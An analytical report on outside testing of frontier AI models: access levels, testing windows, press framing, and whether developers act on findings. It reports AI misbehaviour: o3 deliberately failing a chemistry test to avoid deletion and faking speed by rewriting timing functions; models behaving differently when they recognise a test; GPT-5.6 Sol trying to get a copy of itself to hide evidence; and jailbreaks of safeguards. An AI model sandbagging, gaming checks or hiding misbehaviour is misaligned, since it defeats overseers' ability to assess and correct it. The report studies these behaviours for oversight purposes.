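At AL1, testers have generous black-box access. They can question the model, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), try a version without refusal training, and switch the safety filters on and off. The developer also gives them basic information, such as the standing instructions the model receives and whether the company's own tests had conflicting results. Testers get at least 20 business days.

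AL2 adds what the paper calls grey-box access. Testers can train the model further on their own data, change how it selects tokens, and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. They also get a detailed account of how the developer ran its own evaluations.

AL3 is white-box access. Testers have more than 20 business days to examine and alter the model's internal activity, inspect the safety filters directly and read the developer's full internal test reports. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside tester who had tried this on a closed commercial model.

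Each kind of access lets testers check something they would otherwise have to guess. By reading the chain of thought, they can tell whether a model is unable to answer or is refusing to. With the output probabilities, they can estimate how likely a rare answer is without asking the same question thousands of times, which partly makes up for a short testing period. Further training can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed, giving testers a better idea of the worst the model could do.

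More access doesn't fully make up for a lack of time. A tester with a few days can't read a thick file of internal reports, and the researchers point out that testers usually need more time to use each additional form of access. None of the documented testing windows is clearly long enough for even AL1, which the researchers think supports no more than basic assurance. They based their levels on their own reading of the EU Code, not on a count of what testers missed. But even if the true requirement were half as long, the UK institute's windows for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would have been too short.

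Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who sees token probabilities can work out some of a model's design, and a dishonest one could use the version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Leaked findings about how to get around the safety filters would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with contracts, temporary accounts and connections that let testers use internal data without copying the model. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

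METR had deep access to GPT-5.6 Sol by the standards of earlier tests, but it still did not get a reliable figure for the ability it set out to measure. It had the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the raw chain of thought and a guide from OpenAI to getting the best out of the model. OpenAI also answered a set of questions about its safety claims.

### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testers watch what a model does in a test and infer what it will do after release. The inference works only if the model behaves in much the same way in both settings. A model that never deceives its users and one that deceives them except when it detects a test will get the same clean result if the second model recognises the test, so the result doesn't help the tester tell them apart. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the test then catches 0% of models of the second kind. Extra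 days don't help unless the tester uses them to make the test harder to recognise.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to measure how the belief that it was in a test affected its behaviour. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was in a test, its rate of covert action rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the belief reduced covert behaviour but didn't eliminate it. An ordinary black-box tester couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

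Reading the chain of thought catches only the cases in which a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, and this may miss many others. According to O'Brien's summary of the UK institute's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but it disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Anthropic found a similar gap when it examined the internal activity of a later model, Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, this activity showed signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, while its written reasoning showed such signs in 0.8%.

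The institute has tried to make its tests more realistic, with partial success. In its main test of whether Claude Opus 5 would sabotage safety research, the model mentioned the possibility of a test 9.8% of the time. But when the institute asked it to tell real deployment data from an imitation, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 never sabotaged the research unprompted, and when the institute started it partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in 2 of 1,482 cases. The institute nevertheless told Anthropic that it couldn't be confident this good behaviour would carry over to real use.

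A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, it may not act differently. The institute's caution is still reasonable, because black-box testers can't tell whether a model is acting differently during a test than it would otherwise.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this undermines clean results much more than adverse findings. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. Recognition also affects tests of how a model tends to behave more than tests of what it can do, although a model could fail an ability test on purpose. OpenAI's o3 once did so in an experiment that O'Brien describes. A hidden note in a chemistry test said that high-scoring models would be deleted, and o3 worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score.

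The short testing period for Claude Opus 4.6 limited what Apollo could learn. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. According to the passage that miclchen quotes from Anthropic's system card, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage because it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop. Apollo has since listed Opus 4.6 among the models that speculated in their reasoning about being in a test, a kind of problem that testers can't solve with off-the-shelf tasks.

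Apollo's decision is some of the best evidence for the critics' premise. Apollo is a specialist with access to the model and strong reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic, yet it concluded that it couldn't responsibly offer a judgement in the time it had. Its decision also shows that a tester can refuse to have its name attached to testing it considers inadequate.

Three months later Apollo did assess GPT-5.5, although that model voiced suspicions of a test more often than its predecessors. In a test of whether it would underperform on purpose, it got nearly everything right, but 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an evaluation. Apollo concluded only that it had found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier models it had tested. This comparison needs less support than a verdict that the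 model is safe, but it also depends on how much testers know about the earlier models.

### What a short test can do

Defenders of current practice can fairly object that the length of a testing window doesn't measure the work behind a test. METR has a ready-made set of software tasks, SecureBio has hundreds of unpublished virology questions, and the UK institute has its cyber ranges. When testers run the same tasks on every model, they can see within days whether a new model is better than the last. The UK institute could report that GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to complete its corporate network range, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had already failed at it.

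Prepared tasks become less useful as models improve, however. OpenAI did not run one set of hacking exercises on the stronger version of GPT-5.5 because the ordinary version had already scored about as high as the exercises could measure. METR's software tasks no longer produced reliable results with GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers can work quickly with old tasks only while new models resemble earlier ones, and a frontier release is most worrying when it differs from earlier models.

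Some testing windows have grown. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, but then about three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5. The UK institute's windows for Anthropic's models shrank, from about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 less than five months later. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.6, so two government testers got different amounts of time with the same model. With so few cases, it's hard to find a trend. The time a tester gets seems to depend more on the developer and the launch date than on any rule.

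The defenders have a stronger case when they point out that several testers now get versions with fewer safeguards. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for SecureBio and gave both CAISI and the UK institute a checkpoint that refused less. This partly removed one of the most common reasons for a misleadingly clean result, but the model still refused so often on one of SecureBio's tests that the analysis suffered.

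A short test can find a serious flaw. The UK institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't confirm before the model's release that the final safeguards worked.

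A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Before Anthropic released Opus 5, the company Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking its safeguards. It completed one harmful task with a prompt tailored to that task but found no new universal jailbreak. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none of the tasks. If a universal jailbreak for Opus 5 were as easy to find as the one for GPT-5.5, 100 hours would probably have been enough, so the result is evidence that the safeguards are stronger. It is weaker evidence that they would withstand an attacker who had months.

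The premise therefore holds, but more narrowly than critics sometimes claim. Short tests can often show that a problem exists but can seldom rule one out, and a developer who cites an outside test as grounds for confidence in a release usually needs it to rule problems out.

### Harm before the final checkpoint

A better test of the final checkpoint would still miss some hazards, because they arise before that checkpoint exists. METR described three in 2025. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use the model without the developer's safeguards. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research, while it is still being trained or used only inside the company.

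Theft is an especially awkward risk because a developer can't remove it by withdrawing a model from the public or ending internal use. Somebody may steal the weights as long as they exist. METR wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to secure the weights before building anything more powerful. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before putting a model into wide internal use.

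After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Axios reported. Apollo would like outsiders to review training runs also. It concedes that developers know their own runs better than any outsider could, but argues that spotting the beginnings of scheming takes different skills from building models, and that an outside organisation could gather those skills and apply them to several developers. The reviewers could see sensitive material and publish only their conclusion. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the job.

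A test at release can also come too early. UK AISI has proposed repeating tests whenever the risk may have changed, for example when a model in training overtakes the previous best, when a developer connects a released model to new tools, or when outside researchers discover how to get better performance from it.

The final checkpoint is still the right thing to test for some purposes. If the worry is that a member of the public will use a model to grow a pathogen, testers need to examine something very close to what the public will get. METR says testing before release is likely necessary and expects it to prevent many harms from outside users, but objects to treating a model as harmless until launch day.

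METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows both problems, hidden behaviour and late testing. OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company and told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so blatant, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. To find out, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't give them.

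## What the public, the press and lawmakers infer from a named tester

The critics' second premise is that people infer more from a tester's involvement than the tests support. Critics often assert this but seldom measure it. Testers' and developers' claims are on record, but evidence about what other people then believe is scattered and differs between the general public, journalists, business customers and lawmakers.

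### Testers' own disclaimers

In 2024, METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* because people were confused about what it did. METR wrote that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described those tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR had lacked the access for a proper evaluation, its findings were confidential, and nobody formally expected them to inform the decision to release. It wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it found something really concerning.

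METR's statement is some of the best evidence for the premise, because METR would hardly have issued it if people had understood the pilots correctly. It also suggests that a caveat in a system card reaches few people. OpenAI had already explained in GPT-4's system card that the testers had neither the ability to train the model further nor access to the version it released, and that reliably judging that version's dangerous abilities would require both. A year later, many people in AI safety, who are more likely than most to read system cards, still believed that METR routinely tested models before release.

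UK AISI declines to call any system safe because it considers the science too young for outside tests to work as certification. It also doesn't test every model. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, it selects models by estimating the risk that they have harmful capabilities. Taken literally, then, the institute's involvement means that it thought a model might be dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of approval.

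The same document records that when the leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing, they also agreed on a shared objective of "supporting public trust in AI safety." That objective is reasonable if the tests justify the trust, but it gives companies and governments a reason to describe the tests generously.

A press release for the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how this can happen. The UK government stressed that the report covered controlled tests and did not assess real-world risks. Within a paragraph of that caveat, it described how the institute helps companies fix vulnerabilities, then wrote in the next sentence of "making sure these technologies are safe and reliable". This was an overstatement, because the institute itself says its tests can't ensure that.

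### What developers write in system cards

Developers tend to use modest language when they name testers. In a post about external testing, OpenAI lists METR's time-horizon measurement and SecureBio's virology test among the outside assessments of GPT-5. It says testers had early checkpoints and describes the independent evaluations as a supplement to those it ran under its own safety framework. The post's wording does not imply that a tester approved the model.

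Recent system cards give more detail about testers' access and the limits of the tests than about timing. In the cards for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI and Anthropic gave few or no dates for the outside tests but disclosed what the UK institute had been unable to establish. A careful reader of these passages has little excuse for treating the tests as proof that the models are safe, but someone who sees only the testers' names has to guess how much testing each one did.

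Readers may rely more on testers' names when they can't follow the rest of the evidence, and developers often make it hard to follow. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to interpret tests for chemical and biological risk. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one developer, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were met by none. No developer gave an example question, fully described how it had elicited the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong.

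The last of these omissions is the most serious, because readers can't tell whether a score is reassuring if the developer doesn't say which score would have counted as dangerous. In its o3 report, OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain how it had concluded that o3 had not yet reached that point.

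Missing comparisons can hide a lot. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. (On one test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had, so that comparison flatters the model.)

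OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, an outside tester, corrected the impression left by OpenAI's report when it later ran its recommended version, which requires models to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

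It is also often unclear how well developers elicited their models' abilities. Meta's hacking tests seemed to rule out dangerous abilities, but when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier obtained 0.51 with the model's predecessor. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

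Reed and colleagues deliberately chose three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, so other developers' reports were probably worse. Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some details about biological weapons, so the researchers gave credit for a withheld detail if an outside party had vouched for it. A tester's name in a system card can give readers useful evidence when it is attached to a specific claim, such as one about a withheld detail.

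### Which caveats survive in the press

In April 2025, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* was about how little time METR had to test o3. The article quoted two of METR's caveats. The first was that METR had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools around the model, so a longer effort would probably get higher scores. The second was that testing before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

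This counts against the premise, since anyone who read the story would have trusted the test less. Yet METR's three weeks with o3 are among the longest documented testing windows for any outside tester. Journalists had no list comparing testing windows, and they probably noticed this one because METR complained about it in its own post. A tester's freedom to publish such a post may affect what the public learns more than the length of the test does.

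Other coverage of the same test was partly accurate but overstated METR's role. The Decoder, a technology news site, called METR's work "external audits", a description METR had rejected for its earlier pilots. But it gave the length of the test and reported that o3 had tried to cheat in roughly 1–2% of test runs. In one of them, the model rewrote the timing functions so that its program appeared to run extremely fast. Readers may have overestimated METR's role, but they are unlikely to have come away thinking too well of o3.

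Journalists have also reported fairly technical complaints. In a 2025 article on pressure to speed up OpenAI's safety testing, The Decoder explained that testers often worked on checkpoints. It cited a former employee who considered this bad practice, and OpenAI's reply that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

In May 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute published tests of four models that were already public. Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs* led with the failures, opening with a joke about AI being less safe than its makers suggest. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* kept the caveat that the results were a snapshot and did not designate any system "safe" or "unsafe". The institute didn't name the models, so no company could have used the results to advertise one.

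The main caveat in the institute's December 2025 trends report was that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) put this in the headline. Computer Weekly mentioned it too, but in the same sentence reported "huge strides", mainly that testers now needed hours instead of minutes to find a universal jailbreak. Both articles were accurate, but a hurried reader would have found the second more reassuring.

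By autumn 2026, coverage was usually sceptical. In Scientific American, Krywko called testers "auditors" but warned that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brookings titled a 2026 piece *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. In *AI assessors says current science hasn't caught up to the safety measures*, Huo and Inskeep (2026) reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI said they were working with evaluators "to make sure their products are safe", but added the evaluators' warning that the science lags behind what people want from it. The summary of a longer version by Huo (2026), *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, says the companies are trying to make their products "safer", which outside tests can support much better than a claim that the products are safe. The headline still describes a test of whether a model is safe.

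When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in November, coverage again focused on the gap between Sam Altman's promise and the access they got. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

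Most of these journalists kept the caveats, and several led with them. But the sample is skewed, because all these articles are about testing. A test that finds nothing rarely gets its own article. It is more likely to appear as a line in a story about a new model, where there's little room for caveats, and these few articles can't show how often readers see only that line. The press also overstated outside testing around the 2023 summit in Britain.

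### Experiments on labels and trust

The general public starts out sceptical of AI companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both company self-assessment and government testing. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also favoured AI labels from an unbiased third party. But a preference for outside testing doesn't show how people interpret a particular test.

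The experiments below come closer to answering that question, but they study certification labels on more ordinary AI products rather than pre-release tests of frontier models. Their results conflict on whether labels raise trust.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest as much of it as they liked. The first group got an AI adviser with no quality assurance. The second group got the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars. The third group read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the adviser worked correctly. The last group got a certified human adviser.

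The assurances had almost no effect on trust. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI was 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The type of assurance accounted for 0.3% of the variation in trust, which could easily be due to chance. The average investment rose slightly, from about €51,700 with no assurance to €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but individual choices varied so much that this rise could also be due to chance.

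The wording may have influenced the result, because people who saw the certificate also read that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. If that sentence limited their trust, testers have a good reason to print the limits of their tests next to their findings. Participants may instead have ignored the certificate. Either way, people who saw the proof felt more confident that they understood how the adviser worked (3.30 on a five-point scale, against 2.95 with no assurance), perhaps because reading about the check felt like reading about the product.

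*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) did find that labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The survey asked 302 people, chosen to match the Swiss census, about uses of AI ranging from route planning to medical diagnosis. In 12 interviews, the researchers also found that labels eased worries about data protection more than worries about how well the AI performs.

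In three experiments reported in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), a simple label also raised people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. The 128 participants in the first experiment had an average age of 28 and were recruited through social media and direct messages, so its results may not hold for the wider public.

The disagreement may arise partly because a label's effect depends on its issuer's reputation. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Most people have probably never heard of METR or Apollo Research, so those names may have little effect on the general public. They should mean more to people who follow AI policy, and a government institute's name may mean more to everyone.

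Another explanation, from earlier research that Tausch and colleagues review, is that labels raise trust only when it is below a certain level. If so, a tester's name could raise trust considerably, because the public has little confidence in AI companies.

False legitimacy also depends on whether people notice how strong an assurance is. In the robo-adviser experiment, a mathematical guarantee earned no more trust than a certificate for good procedures, although it is a far stronger assurance. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people understood seals for mathematical verification least but wanted that kind of check most. An older study of online shopping comes closest to what critics describe. An accountants' seal called WebTrust covered only a shop's business and security practices, but Houston and Taylor found in 1999, as Tausch and colleagues recount, that it also led customers to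 expect better products.

People respond to differences in trustworthiness when a label grades them. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Higher grades increased people's trust in the product, their willingness to use it and the price they put on it. This supports Brundage and colleagues' proposal to label audits with assurance levels.

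Pfeuffer's results also suggest why developers might not volunteer for such a scheme. People rated products with no label about the same as products with an intermediate one, so a developer whose testing deserved a low grade would do better to display none. De Almeida and colleagues, however, found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. If both effects carry over to frontier models, developers lose little by not mentioning testing until competitors start to advertise theirs, at which point even a weak test by a reputable tester becomes worth having.

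It is uncertain how much of this carries over to system cards. The participants were shown an assurance and judged products they could imagine using, whereas few members of the public open a system card. Most of the labels also meant that a product had met some standard. A system card that names METR conveys less, so its effect on trust may be smaller. But misreadings may last longer, because disasters are too rare to give people much feedback. In the robo-adviser experiment, people changed their minds about the adviser mostly after they learned whether it had made or lost money.

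The premise is therefore plausible but unproven for the general public. The experiments provide good evidence that people misjudge what an assurance covers and how strong it is, but much weaker evidence that a tester's name makes them trust a release more.

### Business customers

Overconfidence could do the most direct harm among business customers, because it could lead a hospital or bank to accept a model it would otherwise refuse as too risky. Supporters of outside testing want customers to use the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists procurement decisions and greater public trust among the things third-party evaluation can help with.

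Businesses get more cautious advice. The business magazine Raconteur drew on the UK institute's evaluations of 22 anonymised models, all of which were vulnerable to jailbreaks. In 1.8 million attempts, testers had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Raconteur concluded from these public results that firms in regulated industries could no longer leave security to trusted vendors and had to run their own tests.

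Large customers can also pay contractors such as Booz Allen, a defence and technology firm, to evaluate AI systems for them. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations focus on performance and omit things a buyer needs to know, such as how often a model writes code with security holes. A pre-release test for biological weapons wouldn't measure that either. Customers with their own experts will probably recognise this, but a small firm may take a well-known tester's name as a general recommendation. This is a guess, because advice in a magazine and the services on sale don't show what buyers believe.

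### Lawmakers and officials

Some lawmakers expect more from testers than testers say they can deliver. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, wrote a 2026 law that sets standards for independent organisations that check AI systems. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), first published by CalMatters, he predicts that evaluators who understand the technology will "hold them accountable so that they create safe products". The UK institute, which has one of the largest testing teams in the world, thinks the science can't yet certify that a product is safe. McNerney was talking about what testing could become with proper standards, however, and he may be realistic about what current audits can do.

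Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who was also behind California's new evaluator laws, is warier. She pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, and that some had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they weren't saying. So at least one of the lawmakers who have worked most closely on the subject understands the main weakness of voluntary testing.

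Some officials in Washington distrust the testers, so the critics' account does not fit them. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the top companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier developers.

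These doubts about testers did not move the White House towards stricter rules. It preferred that the industry police itself, and one official justified this by citing the companies' expertise, saying, "These people are not 12-year-olds." That argument relies on trust in the developers and would be just as strong if no outsider had ever tested a model.

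## Whether outside findings change what developers release

A short test can make a model's release safer if the developer acts on the findings, even if the test could never show that the model is safe. The critics' third premise is that findings seldom change what developers release. If they are right, much outside testing is close to being just for show, however skilled the testers are. The premise is hard to check because a developer can fix a flaw before launch without telling anyone.

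### How often developers respond in public

The best attempt at a count is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

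Most of these findings gave developers nothing to fix. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that may point to a credible safety hazard. They judged hazards by the developers' own public safety frameworks, so a company can't easily dismiss these findings as concerns it doesn't share. Of the 211, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

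For each of the 179 findings, they looked for an adequate response from the company. A response counted only if the company had taken a specific, proportionate measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it. By this definition, 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%) had no adequate response.

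The attribution rule excludes many possible cases. For example, OpenAI cites a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside testers may well have found flaws that OpenAI then fixed, but the statement is too general to match to a particular finding.

The researchers also found evidence that policymakers had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

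### What the 86% leaves out

Private fixes leave no public trace, so 86% is an upper limit on the share of these findings that developers ignored, and the true share could be much lower. To have dealt properly with even half of the 179 findings, developers would need to have quietly fixed 65 of the 154, or about two in five. That is possible, because describing a security fix means admitting a flaw and may help attackers. But companies also have a reason to publicise their fixes, since crediting a tester makes them look responsive.

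The 449 reports also include tests that outsiders ran after release and without the company's involvement, so the figure is not a rate for pre-deployment tests. An academic who tests a model months after its launch can't change that launch, and the developer may never read the paper. Developers probably respond more often to testers they invited, because they have already assigned staff to work with those testers, but the study doesn't measure this.

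The study's count also leaves out findings that were never publicly reported. Charnock and colleagues point out that a testing contract may have an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. Leaving out these findings makes developers look less responsive than they are if they fixed the hidden flaws, and more responsive if they ignored them.

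Casper and colleagues conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. This matters for false legitimacy because customers and lawmakers have little besides the public record to go on. That record supports the assumption that developers fixed the problem for about one in seven significant findings from outside testers.

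### Flaws that developers fixed

The most detailed accounts of fixes come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both described their work with the British and American government institutes on 12 September 2025.

In May 2025, the UK institute began to attack the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this work continued through the launch of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute probed prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tried again. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, while others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to retrain parts of the classifiers that screen for harmful content.

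OpenAI doesn't give dates for the individual fixes, so some may have come after a launch. But the institute started working on prototypes about two months before the first launch, so at least some fixes were very likely in place when the products launched. OpenAI also reports the institute's view that the safeguards as a whole became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone trying to develop a universal jailbreak would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they succeeded.

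OpenAI's staff and other outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours testing the biological safeguards, yet the institute still found a good deal to report. This suggests that the institute did more than repeat OpenAI's work, and that OpenAI might not have found the same flaws alone.

Individual experts also led OpenAI to make changes. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent through OpenAI's red-teaming network. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers deployed fixes before launch.

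Anthropic also changed its safeguards in response to findings from both institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection of disguised requests. In one case it restructured the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only one attack out of a whole class. When it published its account, it was still using the latest jailbreak to improve its defences.

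Testers found one of the more alarming flaws only after release. CAISI, the American institute, used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it attacked the public version. It found two vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

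CAISI first thought these flaws were useless to an attacker, and realised its mistake only after further analysis. A tester whose work stopped on launch day might have reported them as harmless. The case is good evidence that OpenAI responds to outsiders, but the fix came too late to change the release.

All of these accounts depend heavily on companies that benefit from looking responsive, and the institutes confirmed them without adding much. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from NIST, the federal standards agency, mentions "concrete security improvements" and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. Still, two government bodies would probably not endorse a description of their own work that they knew to be false,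 and the companies describe specific flaws, which is riskier for them than claiming a general improvement.

The institutes had much better access than most outside testers get. OpenAI gave the UK institute its internal policies on biological misuse, the reasoning of its safety monitors, and models with some guardrails removed. Anthropic gave the testers direct access to its classifiers' scores and talked to them daily at critical times. OpenAI concluded that continuing collaborations can achieve more than one-off tests before a release. The cases that best support outside testing therefore involved deep access over months, and a tester with three working days can't expect the same results.

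Brief outside tests can still lead developers to make changes. The UK institute's six-hour search for a jailbreak led OpenAI to update GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Nearly all the fixes in these cases changed safeguards or the product around the model. A developer can often adjust a filter or a monitoring rule in days, without moving the launch date. A fault in the model itself, such as a tendency to deceive users, may take more training to correct, which could delay the release. The documented cases show that developers act on outside findings when the fixes are fairly quick and easy, but they provide much less evidence of what a developer would do if a finding threatened the launch.

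### Whether an outside finding has delayed a release

The closest case is GPT-5.6. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer the model only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government approved a wide release after CAISI did further testing and the company met officials. The public got the model on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release.

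This was a real delay, and outside testing was part of the reason for it. But no public account mentions a test result that prompted the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that the government wanted to test new models before they became widely available, so the delay allowed time for testing and didn't follow from an adverse finding. The defenders would have stronger evidence if CAISI had then found a hazard and the developer had held the release until it was fixed. That may have happened during the two weeks, but neither side has reported it.

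GPT-5.6 is also a doubtful example of voluntary testing. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* noted that the request came two weeks after the White House sent Anthropic an export control directive that led the company to take its most advanced models offline for all customers. OpenAI had seen what could happen to a developer that fell out with the government. teiss reported that Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but complained, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

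It's even less clear whether a finding prompted the directive to Anthropic. Soon afterwards OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model that rivalled Anthropic's Mythos, but it faced much less political resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) cited this difference in asking what had triggered the government's concerns. If models with similar abilities were treated so differently, a test of those abilities probably doesn't fully explain the directive.

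Such cases are hard to settle because the government's testing framework is confidential. In September, the group Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records about it, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the framework as only very partly revealed. A government tester could have changed the terms of a release under this framework without the public learning of it.

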